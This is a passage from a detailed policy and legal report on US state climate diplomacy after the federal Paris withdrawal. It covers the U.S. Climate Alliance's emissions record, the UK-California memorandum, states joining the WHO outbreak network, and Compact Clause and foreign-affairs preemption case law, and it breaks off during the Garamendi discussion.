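Much of the decline has come from nationwide changes in the energy market. The biggest has been the shift from coal, first to natural gas and more recently to renewable energy, according to The Wire's coverage of Rhodium's work. This shift also explains much of the members' own record. Their emissions from electricity have fallen 45 percent since 2005, and the U.S. Climate Alliance itself describes the recent fall as consistent with national trends. The shift away from coal can continue even against federal policy. Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reported that the power sector was on track to emit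 less carbon dioxide in 2026, despite record electricity demand and the administration's efforts to support coal.

State laws still deserve some of the credit. Annual US renewable electricity generation grew by 740 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2024, and state laws required about 300 of those, according to the Alliance. Developers built the remaining projects because they were profitable, often with the help of federal tax credits. The laws may have added less than 300 terawatt-hours, because developers would have built some of the required projects anyway. They may also have added more, if the early requirements created enough demand to bring down the price of wind and solar power for everyone.

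Transportation offers the best evidence that states made a difference. Alliance members' transportation emissions fell 17 percent between 2005 and 2023, while those in the rest of the country stayed flat. Federal fuel-economy rules applied everywhere, so they cannot easily explain the gap. Many member states had adopted California's stricter vehicle standards and offered incentives for electric cars, and 70 percent of the country's zero-emission vehicles are in member states. Faster population growth in non-member states could account for some of the difference. Even if the vehicle standards explain most of it, state regulators, not the Alliance, were responsible for them, and California's program is much older than the Alliance.

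Federal policy also shaped the members' results. In E3's projections, which hold state policy constant, the federal rollbacks reduce the members' expected emissions cut for 2035 by nine percentage points. Some apparent state progress in the early 2020s therefore probably came from federal subsidies that states helped residents and companies claim.

None of the analyses by Rhodium, E3 or the University of Maryland estimates what emissions would have been if the Alliance had never formed. The Alliance counts more than 2,300 climate actions by its members since 2017, but that total includes actions they took regardless of the coalition. A study of its effect would have to compare states that joined with similar states that did not, before and after they joined. States that left, such as Nevada and Louisiana, could provide a second comparison. Even then there would be few cases, and a state usually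 joined or left when a new governor took office, which can change climate policy by itself.

The most plausible benefit of membership is the Alliance's practical help, which may let a small state write a building code or methane rule sooner. No one has measured how much this reduces emissions, and any effect is probably modest compared with that of the state laws.

### What the states could not replace

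Groups outside the federal government have replaced its emissions measurement better than any other federal task. Gina McCarthy, co-chair of America Is All In and a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, promised in October 2025 that the coalition would track and submit the country's progress if the federal government refused. The *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, the University of Maryland's replacement for the federal inventory, covers 1990 to 2024 and follows the international guidelines. Other countries can use its figures, but only a national government can file an official inventory under the UN climate convention.

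Federal money is much harder to replace. According to the Center for Global Sustainability, the 2025 budget law ended hundreds of billions of dollars of domestic clean energy investment. States can offer their own incentives, but few could afford to match federal tax credits on that scale. Governors who join the Alliance promise nothing that would replace the canceled pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects abroad.

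States also cannot restore the national pledge. The UN's latest assessment of global emissions found that the world would warm by 2.6 degrees Celsius this century if other countries kept their pledges, 0.3 degrees more than the UN had estimated a year earlier (Harlan 2026, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*). The decision to abandon the American pledge contributed to that increase.

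American negotiators could also use a national pledge to bargain, offering deeper US emissions cuts in return for deeper cuts from China or India. Newsom could make promises only for California, and he had no seat in the talks, so he couldn't trade them there for other countries' commitments.

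## What do states sign with foreign governments and international bodies?

Governors have no seat in the climate talks, but states can still sign documents with foreign governments, mostly memorandums of understanding, and some state agencies join international networks that admit members other than countries. California did both within four weeks in early 2026. States have long signed memorandums, but no one had a good count of them until 2020.

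### How many agreements are there?

In 2019 the Trump administration sued California over its agreement to link carbon markets with Quebec. A federal district court rejected the suit, but the case showed that neither side knew whether other states had signed anything similar. To find out, Ryan Scoville, a law professor at Marquette University, and a research assistant filed more than 650 public-records requests in 2020. They asked every major department and agency in all 50 states for copies of all commitments to foreign governments then in force (Scoville 2022, *New Evidence on the Role of Subnational Diplomacy*).

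The states disclosed more than 600 commitments. Scoville has since built a database that also includes older documents, some from the 1940s. It now holds more than 1,200 commitments on over 5,400 pages, according to HeinOnline's *U.S. State Commitments with Foreign Governments*. The total is probably still an undercount, because the method depends on agencies finding their records and agreeing to release them.

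HeinOnline's *New Database* gives a breakdown from when the database held only about 750 commitments. The table shows the six states and the six foreign partners with the most agreements.

| US state | Agreements | Foreign partner | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 94 | China | 115 |
| Maryland | 68 | Canada | 94 |
| Texas | 43 | Mexico | 59 |
| Washington | 41 | Japan | 49 |
| Hawaii | 34 | Taiwan | 36 |
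| New York | 34 | Germany | 35 |

California has signed the most agreements, but no more than about a sixth of the total. Republican states also sign them. Texas ranks third, and Idaho, with 31 agreements, has more than Michigan.

China's lead is fairly new. A 2009 study by the law professor Duncan Hollis found 70 state agreements with Canada and 61 with China or Taiwan. By 2020, 24 states had agreements with mainland China, mostly on trade and investment.

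Besides climate, states have signed agreements on farming, education, policing, insurance, public health and emergency management. New Jersey has a sister-state agreement with Gujarat in India, and Indiana has a trade memorandum with the United Kingdom.

Some agreements cover sensitive technology. Scoville found well over a dozen that promote cooperation with China in strategic industries, including a 2016 agreement between New York and China on nanotechnology and a 2006 arrangement between Idaho and China's commerce ministry on semiconductors. Several agreements signed by different states share the same layout and wording, which suggests to him that Chinese officials drafted them. He worries that such agreements encourage private deals that break US export controls, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether anything has come of them.

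Scoville's full study, *The International Commitments of the Fifty States* (2023), found that about a quarter of the agreements use mandatory words such as "shall". The agreement between California and Quebec is one of these. Most of the rest are political commitments. The difference may matter less in practice than on paper, because the governments are unlikely to sue each other over either kind. They often keep even nonbinding promises, to protect their reputations or to keep the other side cooperating.

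States almost never ask Congress to consent to their agreements with foreign governments. In 1870 Congress approved an agreement between New York and Canada to build a bridge over the Niagara River. Since then it has acted on only about a dozen such agreements, and the ones it approved dealt with bridges, highways, firefighting or emergency management. The executive branch used to be stricter. In 1936 the State Department told California that it would need the consent of Congress to waive registration fees for cars from Baja California in return for the same treatment there. After the Second World War, as trade and travel grew, federal officials largely stopped objecting.

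### What California and the United Kingdom agreed

Newsom and Ed Miliband, then the British energy secretary, signed the UK and California governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* in London on February 16, 2026, three weeks after the second US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect. The memorandum has a preamble and ten short sections.

In the memorandum's preamble, both governments support the goals of the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention. They also cite their own legal targets of net zero by 2050 for the United Kingdom and carbon neutrality by 2045 for California. The preamble is the closest the memorandum comes to promising to uphold the Paris Agreement, and it adds nothing to what each government's law already required.

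Section I of the UK–California agreement sets out the shared aims, and Section II lists the subjects for cooperation. Most concern energy and the environment, such as offshore wind, hydrogen, power grids, carbon markets, methane, electric vehicles, water and farming. One item covers research and academic cooperation, "including on artificial intelligence, quantum technology, and fusion". The preamble also mentions the "responsible advancement" of AI, but no section deals with testing AI models, reporting accidents or regulating developers. AI seems to have been a minor concern, since it is not among the priorities in the UK government's accompanying summary, *UK–California climate and energy agreement* (2026).

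Under Sections III to V of the memorandum, the British energy department and the California Environmental Protection Agency are to write an action plan together and serve as contact points. Their joint activities "may include" policy discussions, workshops, training, industry visits and pilot projects with universities. The memorandum sets no deadline for the action plan and no measure of success, so it would be hard to say that either government had failed to carry it out.

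Section VI makes the memorandum between California and the United Kingdom voluntary and rules out legal rights, obligations and remedies "in any forum whatsoever". Neither side's commitments depend on what the other does, and each keeps full discretion over how to carry them out. In an ordinary bargain, each side can press the other to perform by threatening to hold back. The two governments gave up that leverage, perhaps because courts consider reciprocity when deciding whether a state agreement needs the consent of Congress.

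Under Section VII, neither government pays the other. Each covers its own costs, and only if it has the funds and staff available. Section VIII makes all activities subject to existing law, so California would not be breaking a promise if a federal statute forced it to stop. Under Section IX, the two governments settle disagreements by consulting each other, without an outside arbitrator.

The memorandum runs for five years, until February 2031, and the two governments can renew it. Under Section X, either can leave at any time by written notice and should try to give 30 days' warning. Projects already under way normally continue. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the memorandum could outlast his term by four years, but his successor could also end it early.

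The United Kingdom had commercial reasons to sign. It has memorandums on economic cooperation with 11 other states, including Florida, according to the UK government's *UK and California deepen ties on clean energy to boost investment*. On the same occasion, Newsom welcomed nearly $1 billion of clean-technology investment from the British company Octopus Energy. The head of Octopus's American business said the memorandum gave investors more confidence. It may have done so, but it does not commit Octopus to anything, and the company was already working with a California utility.

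Trump objected the same day, telling Politico that it was "inappropriate" for Newsom to make such agreements and for the British to deal with him (Cai, 2026, *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal ‘inappropriate’*). He also insulted Newsom and called the state's environmental work a disaster. His complaint was political rather than legal, and Spain still signed a memorandum with California in September 2026. Newsom signed it alongside Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, and it covers subjects including clean energy, electrification, batteries, carbon markets, methane and climate resilience (Governor of California, 2026, *As Trump undermines America’s alliances and energy security*).

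After the memorandum, Miliband still became foreign secretary in July 2026, despite reported White House concerns that he could strain relations between the US and the UK, according to MercoPress' *Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband, no friend of “Trumpism”, White House* (2026).

### Joining the World Health Organization's outbreak network

The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) on January 22, 2026. The next day, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that California would join the WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network. Illinois followed on February 2, New York City on February 5 and New York State on February 10 (Cullinan, 2026, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*).

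Only countries can be members of WHO, but its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, founded in 2000, admits institutions that can help detect and fight outbreaks. The network's more than 360 members include laboratories, universities, nonprofits and government health agencies at various levels. A state health department can therefore apply as an institution with relevant experience, without claiming to represent the United States.

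California mainly gets information. Every week, at 5 a.m. California time, someone from its health department joins a call about health emergencies around the world, according to Michigan Public's *As the U.S. bids adieu to the World Health Organization* (2026). Members also receive regular updates and can use a WHO platform that scans public sources for signs of new outbreaks. Erica Pan, who directs the department, said that this helps the state anticipate threats earlier, but her staff were still learning to use the platform at the time, so the benefit was more expected than demonstrated.

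In return, members share their own reports, offer technical help, and may send staff to an outbreak if asked. Governor Kathy Hochul presented New York's laboratories and skilled workers as the state's contribution.

These arrangements can replace some of what the federal government gave up. Federal officials used to join the weekly calls, but the State Department says the United States will no longer attend regular WHO events. Instead, the federal government is signing health memorandums that offer countries continued aid in exchange for information about outbreaks. By February 2026 it had signed them with 16 countries, all in Africa, according to Cullinan. California can hear about outbreaks in many other places through the network.

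Membership in the network does not give a state the rights or duties of a WHO member. Many WHO meetings are open only to national governments. The International Health Regulations, which set out what countries must do about health risks that could cross borders, bind WHO's member countries but not the network's members. Those countries are also negotiating how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and California has no vote in those talks.

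The benefits also go directly only to states that join. Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health at Duke University, called California's decision "smart and savvy" but warned of a divide between states with good outbreak information and states without it. Pan said California hoped to work with states that do not join. That would help, but their residents would depend on California's goodwill for warnings the federal government used to receive directly.

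Some experts are unsure how much the move accomplishes. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the federal government to keep using WHO's outbreak platform because it would be very hard to replicate. But he told NPR, the public radio network, that California's status was unclear and that joining "could just be a PR stunt". WHO publicly welcomed the new members a few weeks later, which resolves some of his doubt. *What's behind US states joining WHO's outbreak response system* (Ravelo, 2026) reports that global health experts saw the decisions as both symbolic and practical. A governor can join to embarrass the president, and the health department can still use the data.

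California needed no federal signature to join the network. The federal health department replied to NPR that "States do not set U.S. foreign policy," which California had not claimed to do. The network gives a state something more concrete than the British memorandum because the network already has staff, data and a weekly schedule. But states can join only international bodies that admit subnational governments, and those bodies can change their rules.

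### Does Washington keep track?

No federal law generally requires states to report their agreements with foreign governments. The Case-Zablocki Act requires federal agencies to send their international agreements to the State Department, which reports them to Congress. Since September 2023, the law has also covered some nonbinding documents, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. A memorandum like California's would fall under this law only if a federal agency had signed it.

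The State Department does not monitor the states' agreements either. Reta Jo Lewis, who once ran the department's work with state and local governments, told Scoville in 2021 that this was not its responsibility and that states usually sign without consulting it. In 2001, a senator from North Dakota complained to the department about a memorandum in which Missouri and Manitoba agreed to oppose water transfers that would have helped his state. Many months later, the department's legal adviser replied that the Constitution does not specifically assign enforcement of the Compact Clause to the executive branch. The department has even offered to help states word their agreements so they are not binding.

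The public can see even less. States announce their most prominent agreements, and both California and the United Kingdom published the text of theirs. But Scoville found only three technology agreements with China mentioned in official state sources, and only one available online. Some secrecy may be deliberate. Jordan and Klaus (2025), in *Diplomacy in Crisis, Subnational Diplomacy Evolves*, cite research showing that some local officials deal with China more quietly when the economic benefits are strong but the ties look bad politically. The Congressional Research Service notes that US intelligence officials have warned states that China uses these relationships to advance its own interests.

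Scoville wants Congress to make states send the text of every agreement to the State Department by a deadline, and to make the department publish them online. Australia has a similar system. Congress could enforce the rule by denying an agreement any effect until the state submits it, or by withholding related federal funds. He argues this would cost little and would discourage states from breaking the Compact Clause. States might reasonably fear, though, that a hostile administration would use the published agreements to choose whom to sue.

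Congress has considered weaker versions. The first City and State Diplomacy Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Chris Murphy introduced in the 2019–2020 Congress, would have created a public database. Their next version would only have had the State Department track "subnational engagements", defined as formal meetings or events, so it would have covered a signing ceremony but not the agreement itself. The House included the tracking language in a defense bill in 2021, but that language did not become law.

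The Biden administration helped states with their diplomacy instead of policing it. In October 2022 the State Department created a Subnational Diplomacy Unit to coordinate its work with governors and mayors and bring local ideas into foreign policy. The unit's future became uncertain after Trump returned to office. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reported that in May 2025 the department sent Congress a plan to merge, streamline or eliminate about 300 bureaus and offices.

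In June 2026 the House passed a provision by Rep. Ted Lieu that would create an Office of Subnational Diplomacy by law, according to his office's *Rep. Lieu Applauds House Passage of His Subnational Diplomacy Provision* (2026). This suggests that the State Department no longer had a securely established office for this work. The new office would help states attract foreign investment, counter foreign interference and support US foreign policy. Later that month, Lieu's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed detailed duties for such an office. The office would advise local officials as they negotiate memorandums with foreign governments and warn them about the risks of dealing with "countries of concern". The amendment would not require states to seek this advice or to tell the office what they had signed.

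## Which state agreements need the consent of Congress?

The Constitution bans states from entering treaties, alliances or confederations. Read literally, the Compact Clause also requires the consent of Congress for any other "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign government. But the Supreme Court has long avoided the literal reading, and states treat nearly everything they sign as a third category that needs no consent.

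### How the Supreme Court narrowed the clause

The founders may have taken the difference between a treaty and a compact from Emmerich de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whose book members of the Continental Congress were reading in 1775. For Vattel, a treaty was a lasting arrangement, such as a military alliance, while an agreement was complete once the parties had carried it out, as when they settled a border. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who wrote an influential early commentary on the Constitution, found a version of this distinction too loose to use. He suggested that the forbidden treaties were political ones, in which the parties form an alliance, share a government, give up sovereignty or grant each other general trading rights. He thought compacts dealt with matters between neighbors, such as boundaries, but still needed consent so that Congress could protect the rights of the national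 government.

The Confederacy is the only violation courts have found of the ban on treaties, alliances and confederations. Most disputes since the Civil War have been about compacts.

In *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), the Supreme Court heard its only case about an agreement between a state and a foreign power. Vermont's governor had ordered the arrest of George Holmes, who was wanted for murder in Quebec, so that Canadian authorities could try him. The United States had no extradition treaty with Britain, which then ruled Canada. Chief Justice Roger Taney and three colleagues thought the governor needed the consent of Congress even for an informal understanding with the Canadians. The justices split evenly on whether they could hear the case, so Taney's opinion was not binding. Vermont's court then released Holmes because, by its count, a majority of the justices believed the governor had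 no power to hand him over.

The rule that courts use today comes from *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary dispute. The two states had ratified a boundary in 1803 that their commissioners had marked. More than 85 years later, Virginia asked the U.S. Supreme Court to void it because Congress had never expressly consented. Justice Stephen Field wrote that it made little sense to read the clause literally, as requiring consent for every agreement between states. Massachusetts would need an act of Congress to ship its exhibits to the Chicago World's Fair along New York's Erie Canal, and neighboring states could not join forces against a cholera outbreak until Congress met. Field concluded that the clause covers only "any combination tending to the increase of political power in the states" that may encroach on federal supremacy. Lawyers call this the functional test because courts judge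 an agreement by its effect on federal power and give little weight to its form.

Field did not need the test to decide the case, because he held that Congress had consented implicitly by using the boundary for many years to draw court, tax and election districts. He supported the test with Story's description of treaties, although Story had never applied that description to compacts. In *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged Field's misreading of Story but was reluctant to return to a literal reading of the Compact Clause so late.

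That case concerned a compact on taxing companies that operate in several states. Twenty-one states had joined by 1972. A joint commission could audit a company on their behalf and ask state courts to make it hand over records. Members of Congress had introduced a dozen bills to approve the compact, and none had reached a vote. By seven votes to two, the justices held that it needed no approval, for three reasons:

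- The members gained no power that they would have lacked without the compact.
- They gave up none of their sovereign power to the commission, whose regulations were only advisory.
- Each state could leave whenever it liked.

The companies that sued also complained that the audits conflicted with federal policy on taxing foreign businesses. The justices replied that any state could use the same audit method alone, so the compact did not cause the conflict. They accepted that acting together might strengthen the states in dealing with companies. But the test measures only the states' power relative to the federal government (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

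Justice Byron White objected in dissent that this left the clause with almost no purpose. He thought it must require consent for states to agree to do some things together that each may do alone. The tax commission had opposed bills in Congress and a tax treaty that the president had negotiated with Britain. White argued that more than 20 states speaking through one body have far more influence than they would separately. The majority answered that better lobbying falls well short of encroaching on federal power, because Congress could still override the states.

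In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors, FRS* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that similar banking laws in Massachusetts and Connecticut amounted to a compact. Both laws let buyers from elsewhere in New England, but not from the rest of the country, acquire banks in the state. The laws lacked features that a compact normally has. The two states had set up no joint body, and neither had made its law conditional on what the other did. Each could repeal its law alone, and neither required the other to adopt the same regional limit.

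A court can therefore ask whether a state agreement looks like a compact and whether it increases state power at the expense of the federal government. The signs of a compact are a joint body with real power, action by one side that depends on action by the other, and limits on changing or leaving the agreement unilaterally. An agreement with all these signs still doesn't need Congress's consent if it leaves federal power untouched.

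### How linkage with Quebec works

California and Quebec have linked their carbon markets, so a refinery in California can cover its emissions with permits that Quebec issued. Companies in both places can look for the cheapest emissions cuts across a larger market.

Each government still sets its own cap. According to *United States of America v. State of California* (E.D. Cal. 2020), when the two linked their carbon markets, California aimed to return to its 1990 emissions by 2020, while Quebec aimed for 20 percent below 1990. Quebec also covered some gases that California did not. Linkage leaves both caps in place but can change where the emissions occur. If Quebec companies sell permits to California companies, California can emit more than its own cap allows, and Quebec has to emit less by the same amount.

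A partner with a lax cap would have cheap permits to spare, and companies in California could buy those instead of cutting emissions. California law therefore forbids the state to link with a partner until the governor has made four findings, including that the partner's program is at least as strict as California's.

Governor Jerry Brown made the findings in April 2013. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the market, then amended its regulations to accept Quebec's permits from January 1, 2014. The two governments signed an agreement in September 2013, five months after the amendment. The state relied on this sequence when the federal government sued. The Attorney General of California's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of State Defendants’ Cross-Motion* (2020) argued that the regulations had created the link and that the agreement only expressed an intention to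 keep coordinating.

California and Quebec sell their permits at joint auctions under matching bidding rules. They pay a nonprofit company, Western Climate Initiative, Inc., to host the auctions and run the computer system that tracks permits. Each government has two voting seats on the company's board. California paid the company about $3.8 million for 2012 and 2013. The company cannot set a cap, write a rule, punish a polluter or decide whose permits count. By early 2020 the governments had held 21 joint auctions over six years, which brought California about $12 billion.

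In September 2017, California and Quebec replaced their cap-and-trade agreement with a nearly identical one that included Ontario. The three governments promised to consult each other, keep their programs compatible and give notice before announcing changes. A committee with one member from each government would work out differences. But each government kept its "sovereign right" to change or repeal its own program, and the agreement did not commit any of them to pass new laws.

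The agreement required a government that wanted to withdraw to "endeavor to provide" 12 months' notice, so a government could apparently leave without giving it. Terminating the agreement altogether, however, required the written consent of every party and would take effect a year later.

Ontario's withdrawal soon showed that the notice provision had little force. The province linked its market with California's and Quebec's on January 1, 2018. In June its incoming premier, Doug Ford, announced that it would leave, and two weeks later his cabinet revoked the regulations behind the market. Ontario never notified California or Quebec. California let its companies keep using permits Ontario had already issued, but stopped recognizing the province as a partner. Ontario treated its two allies poorly, but its exit gave California its best evidence that any party could leave at will.

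### Why the court upheld the agreement

The Trump administration sued in October 2019, claiming that the agreement was a forbidden treaty or, if not, a compact made without Congress's consent. Judge William Shubb rejected both claims in March 2020.

The administration called the agreement an "emissions treaty", a phrase it took from a 2007 Supreme Court opinion in which the justices remarked that Massachusetts could not negotiate such a treaty with China or India. Shubb treated the remark as a stray comment. He wrote that he was "at a loss to understand" what the justices had meant, since the case was about whether states could challenge the Environmental Protection Agency in court and involved no treaty.

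He then compared the agreement with the political treaties on Story's list. It created no military alliance or shared government, and it gave up no sovereignty. California had changed its market rules more than five times since 2013 without consulting Quebec. The provision for accepting one kind of permit was also far narrower than the general trading rights in treaties such as the one between the United States and France in 1778.

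In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors of Foreign Relations Law* (2020), a group of law professors who supported California also noted that the administration did not claim the federal government would have to make such an agreement as a treaty. They argued that if the federal government could make the agreement without a treaty, the agreement could hardly be a treaty when California made it.

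On the compact claim, Shubb went through the signs from the 1985 banking case and found none of them.

| Sign of a compact | What California and Quebec had |
|---|---|
| Action that depends on the other side's | California requires a partner to be at least as strict, but its own market can run without a partner |
| A regional limit | A government anywhere can join if the current parties agree |
| A joint body that regulates | A service company with no power over policy |
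| No change or exit alone | All parties must agree to amend or terminate, but each can repeal its own program |

Shubb slightly misread the regional limit. The Supreme Court had considered whether each state required the other to adopt the same limit, while he considered whether the agreement was confined to one region. This probably did not affect the result.

Whether California could leave was a harder question, because the agreement's terms did not let one party terminate it. Shubb reasoned that California could end its participation by repealing its regulations, as Ontario had done. The administration replied that California had too much money at stake to leave, but to Shubb only the legal freedom to leave mattered. The professors noted that courts had not required consent in other cases involving much larger sums, such as the settlement of about $200 billion between 46 states and tobacco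 companies.

Shubb also applied the three points from the 1978 tax case. He had already found that California was free to leave and had handed over no sovereign power, so the only question left was whether the agreement gave the state a power it would otherwise lack. He held that it did not, because states have long had the power to control air pollution. That reasoning clearly covers a cap on California's own emissions, but it is less convincing for joint auctions with a foreign government, which California could not hold alone. However, the Supreme Court had allowed the tax commission's joint audits, which also required more than one state.

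The administration's last argument relied on the Clean Air Act. In that law, Congress consented in advance to states negotiating air-pollution agreements with each other, though the agreements do not bind the states until Congress approves them. The act does not mention agreements with foreign governments, and the administration took this as a refusal to consent to them. Shubb saw no evidence that Congress had considered such agreements. Even if it had, he wrote, declining to consent in advance would not amount to a ban.

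He did not address whether the agreement conflicted with federal foreign policy until a second ruling that July. No appeals court reviewed his reading of the Compact Clause, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Should agreements with foreign powers face a stricter rule?

The Supreme Court developed the functional test for agreements between states and has never said whether it applies to agreements with foreign governments. Both sides acknowledged this in 2020. But according to the professors, the administration did not ask for a stricter rule, so Shubb adopted the functional test without hearing the strongest argument against it. A future administration could make that argument.

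Its best evidence comes from the Articles of Confederation, the charter that preceded the Constitution. Under the Articles, a state needed consent from Congress for any "agreement" with a foreign king or state, but states needed consent for deals with each other only if they were making a treaty, confederation or alliance. They made ordinary agreements without it, such as a 1785 pact between Virginia and Maryland on fishing and navigation in the Potomac River and Chesapeake Bay. In his 1978 dissent, White gave a likely reason for the difference: Congress could settle a dispute between two states, but a dispute with a foreign country could end in war.

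Because the Constitution covers agreements between states and agreements with foreign governments in the same clause, the professors conclude that one test should apply to both. But the framers may instead have raised agreements between states to the strict standard that foreign ones already had to meet. James Madison had complained about compacts that states made without consent, including the one between Virginia and Maryland. If the framers did that, Field relaxed the rule in 1893 for practical reasons that do not obviously extend to foreign agreements. All his examples, from the canal to the cholera outbreak, involved two American states.

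The only Supreme Court case about a foreign agreement, *Holmes*, also points toward a stricter rule. Taney believed that the framers had meant to cut off all communication between the states and foreign powers. In 1978 the Court described his opinion as consistent with the functional test, because extradition to another country was a federal power in any case. That is a fair account of the result, but not of Taney's broader reasoning. Federal officials once took a view similar to Taney's. In 1909 the attorney general advised that Minnesota could not make an agreement about a dam on the Canadian border without consent, because the Constitution barred states from making any agreement with a foreign power on their own.

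Most later authority supports the functional test. North Dakota's highest court applied it in 1917 to a drainage agreement with Manitoba, and a California appeals court applied it in 1989 to a program that returned children to Mexico. The State Department has also used it, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the weight of authority favors applying it to foreign agreements.

Taney's rule would also threaten many useful arrangements, some of which the professors list. New York and Quebec have exchanged driver's licenses and reported traffic offenses to each other since 1988. North Carolina agreed in 2015 to notify the Mexican consulate when it takes a Mexican child into custody. All 50 states belong to an international association that sets insurance standards. In 2005, eight states, Ontario and Quebec agreed on standards for using water from the Great Lakes. In 2008, Congress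 approved a companion compact among the eight states, but the states never asked it to approve the agreement with the provinces.

This long practice proves less than it seems to, since Congress may have stayed silent because the agreements caused no trouble or because it did not know about them. Scoville needed hundreds of records requests to find the ones he counted. Also, the clause requires Congress to consent, but states now go ahead unless it objects.

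The professors offer one reason for judges to be cautious anyway. Congress had said nothing about the Quebec agreement, and only the president's administration objected to it. If presidents could enforce the clause whenever they disliked a state's policy, they would take over a decision that the Constitution gives to Congress. This is a good argument against letting the president decide which agreements need consent, but it does not establish how strict the rule should be.

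Courts could also keep the functional test and apply it more strictly to foreign agreements. A 2001 State Department memorandum came close to this. Its test was whether an agreement would interfere with the president's responsibility for foreign relations, and it gave weight to binding terms, limits on withdrawal, formal wording and joint bodies. Most memorandums of understanding would still pass. The agreement with Quebec would be a closer case, because it is a formal, continuing arrangement that uses "shall" throughout. This change seems more likely than a return to Taney's rule, which would put hundreds of agreements in doubt at once.

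### What consent would change

Consent from Congress can make a state's commitment harder to undo. Courts have held that when Congress consents to an interstate compact within the scope of the Compact Clause, the compact becomes federal law. It then overrides conflicting state laws, so a new governor or legislature could not abandon it as easily as Ontario abandoned the carbon market, unless the compact allowed that. A president could not cancel it by executive order either. Courts developed this rule for compacts between states and have had little occasion to apply it to agreements with foreign governments.

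Congress can consent before or after the states sign, either expressly or by implication, as it did for the boundary between Virginia and Tennessee. It can also attach conditions and reconsider its approval later. White mentioned a suggestion that these conditions, and the continuing supervision that comes with them, make states reluctant to ask for consent.

Congressional approval does not give an agreement the status of federal law if the agreement falls outside the Compact Clause. California's voluntary memorandum with the United Kingdom creates no obligations to enforce, so it would probably gain little from a vote in Congress.

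Consent is also hardest to get when a state would most want it, which is when it tries to uphold an international commitment after a federal withdrawal. The state is then opposing the president, who can veto a bill that grants consent. States therefore draft their agreements so that they don't need consent. They keep the right to leave at any time, give joint bodies no power and avoid making one side's duties depend on the other's. These choices protect the agreement in court but remove the terms that would make its promises reliable.

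### Are the climate coalitions compacts?

The U.S. Climate Alliance almost certainly does not need Congress's consent. It has staff and an executive committee of governors, but neither can regulate anyone. The Multistate Tax Compact took effect only after seven states adopted it, whereas the Alliance began with three governors and others joined when they chose. Several states have left without asking the rest. Maryland's governor needs the legislature's approval to leave, but Maryland imposed that limit on itself. Every member could adopt the same emissions targets without the Alliance.

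White's dissent contains the best opposing argument. The Alliance's roughly two dozen member states oppose federal climate policy and promise to report their progress to other countries. They probably get more attention abroad together than they would separately. But the majority in 1978 did not count this kind of political influence as encroachment on federal power, and Congress can still override any state's climate law.

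America Is All In is even less like a compact, because its partners promise nothing specific and many of them are companies or universities, which the Compact Clause does not cover.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the carbon market of eastern states that Virginia left and then decided to rejoin, is a closer case. Its members hold joint auctions and accept each other's permits. *The Compact Clause* (2007), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, urged the Supreme Court to use a possible challenge to the market to replace the functional test with one based on categories of agreement, which the Court has not done. Under the current test, the market would probably survive for the same reasons as the link with Quebec, since each state limits its own power plants under its own rules. Virginia's departure in 2023 supports this, because the other members had no power to keep the state in.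 A court later ruled against the departure, but it based the ruling on Virginia's own law.

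## When does federal foreign policy override state law?

A state agreement that does not need the consent of Congress can still be invalid if it conflicts with federal foreign policy, and so can an ordinary state law that involves no foreign partner. Lawyers call this foreign-affairs preemption, and it takes two forms. In conflict preemption, a federal policy overrides a state law that interferes with it. In field preemption, a state law is invalid because it enters an area that the Constitution reserves to the federal government, even if the federal government has no policy on the point.

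The Supreme Court has decided few cases on this question, and none of the leading ones concerns the environment. Lawyers arguing about California's carbon market therefore have to reason from cases about Burma, Holocaust insurance and an inheritance in Oregon.

### Conflict with a federal policy

In June 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies on a state list of firms that did business with Burma, then under a repressive military government. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma. It imposed some immediately and let the president ban new American investment there or waive sanctions for national security reasons. President Bill Clinton banned new investment in May 1997. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, sued Massachusetts.

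In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices agreed that federal law overrode Massachusetts's boycott of companies doing business with Burma. Massachusetts and Congress both wanted to pressure Burma, but Congress had let the president decide how much pressure to apply. He could not relax the state's boycott, so he had less to offer Burma in return for reform. Massachusetts also penalized companies for business that Congress had deliberately left legal.

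The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* listed two broader constitutional questions, on foreign commerce and on the national government's exclusive power over foreign affairs, but the justices in *Crosby* relied only on the federal sanctions law. In *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* (2000), law professor Peter Spiro called the grounds narrow and did not expect the ruling to be the last word. *Crosby* is most useful to a president when Congress has already legislated on the subject.

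Three years later the Supreme Court went further, in a case where the federal policy came from the president alone. The Court's opinion in *American Insurance Association et al. v. Garamendi* (2003) recounts that the Nazi government had confiscated the value of many Jewish life insurance policies, and that after the war insurers often refused to pay on the rest. In 1999 California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose the policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The requirement also covered policies sold by related European companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Holocaust-era Insurance Claims*. An insurer that refused would lose its California license.

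Clinton preferred to negotiate, and in 2000 he made an executive agreement with Germany, which set up a foundation to compensate victims. In return, the United States promised to tell American courts that its foreign policy interests favored using the foundation as the only forum for such claims. It also promised to try to persuade state governments to respect this. Insurance companies then challenged the California law.

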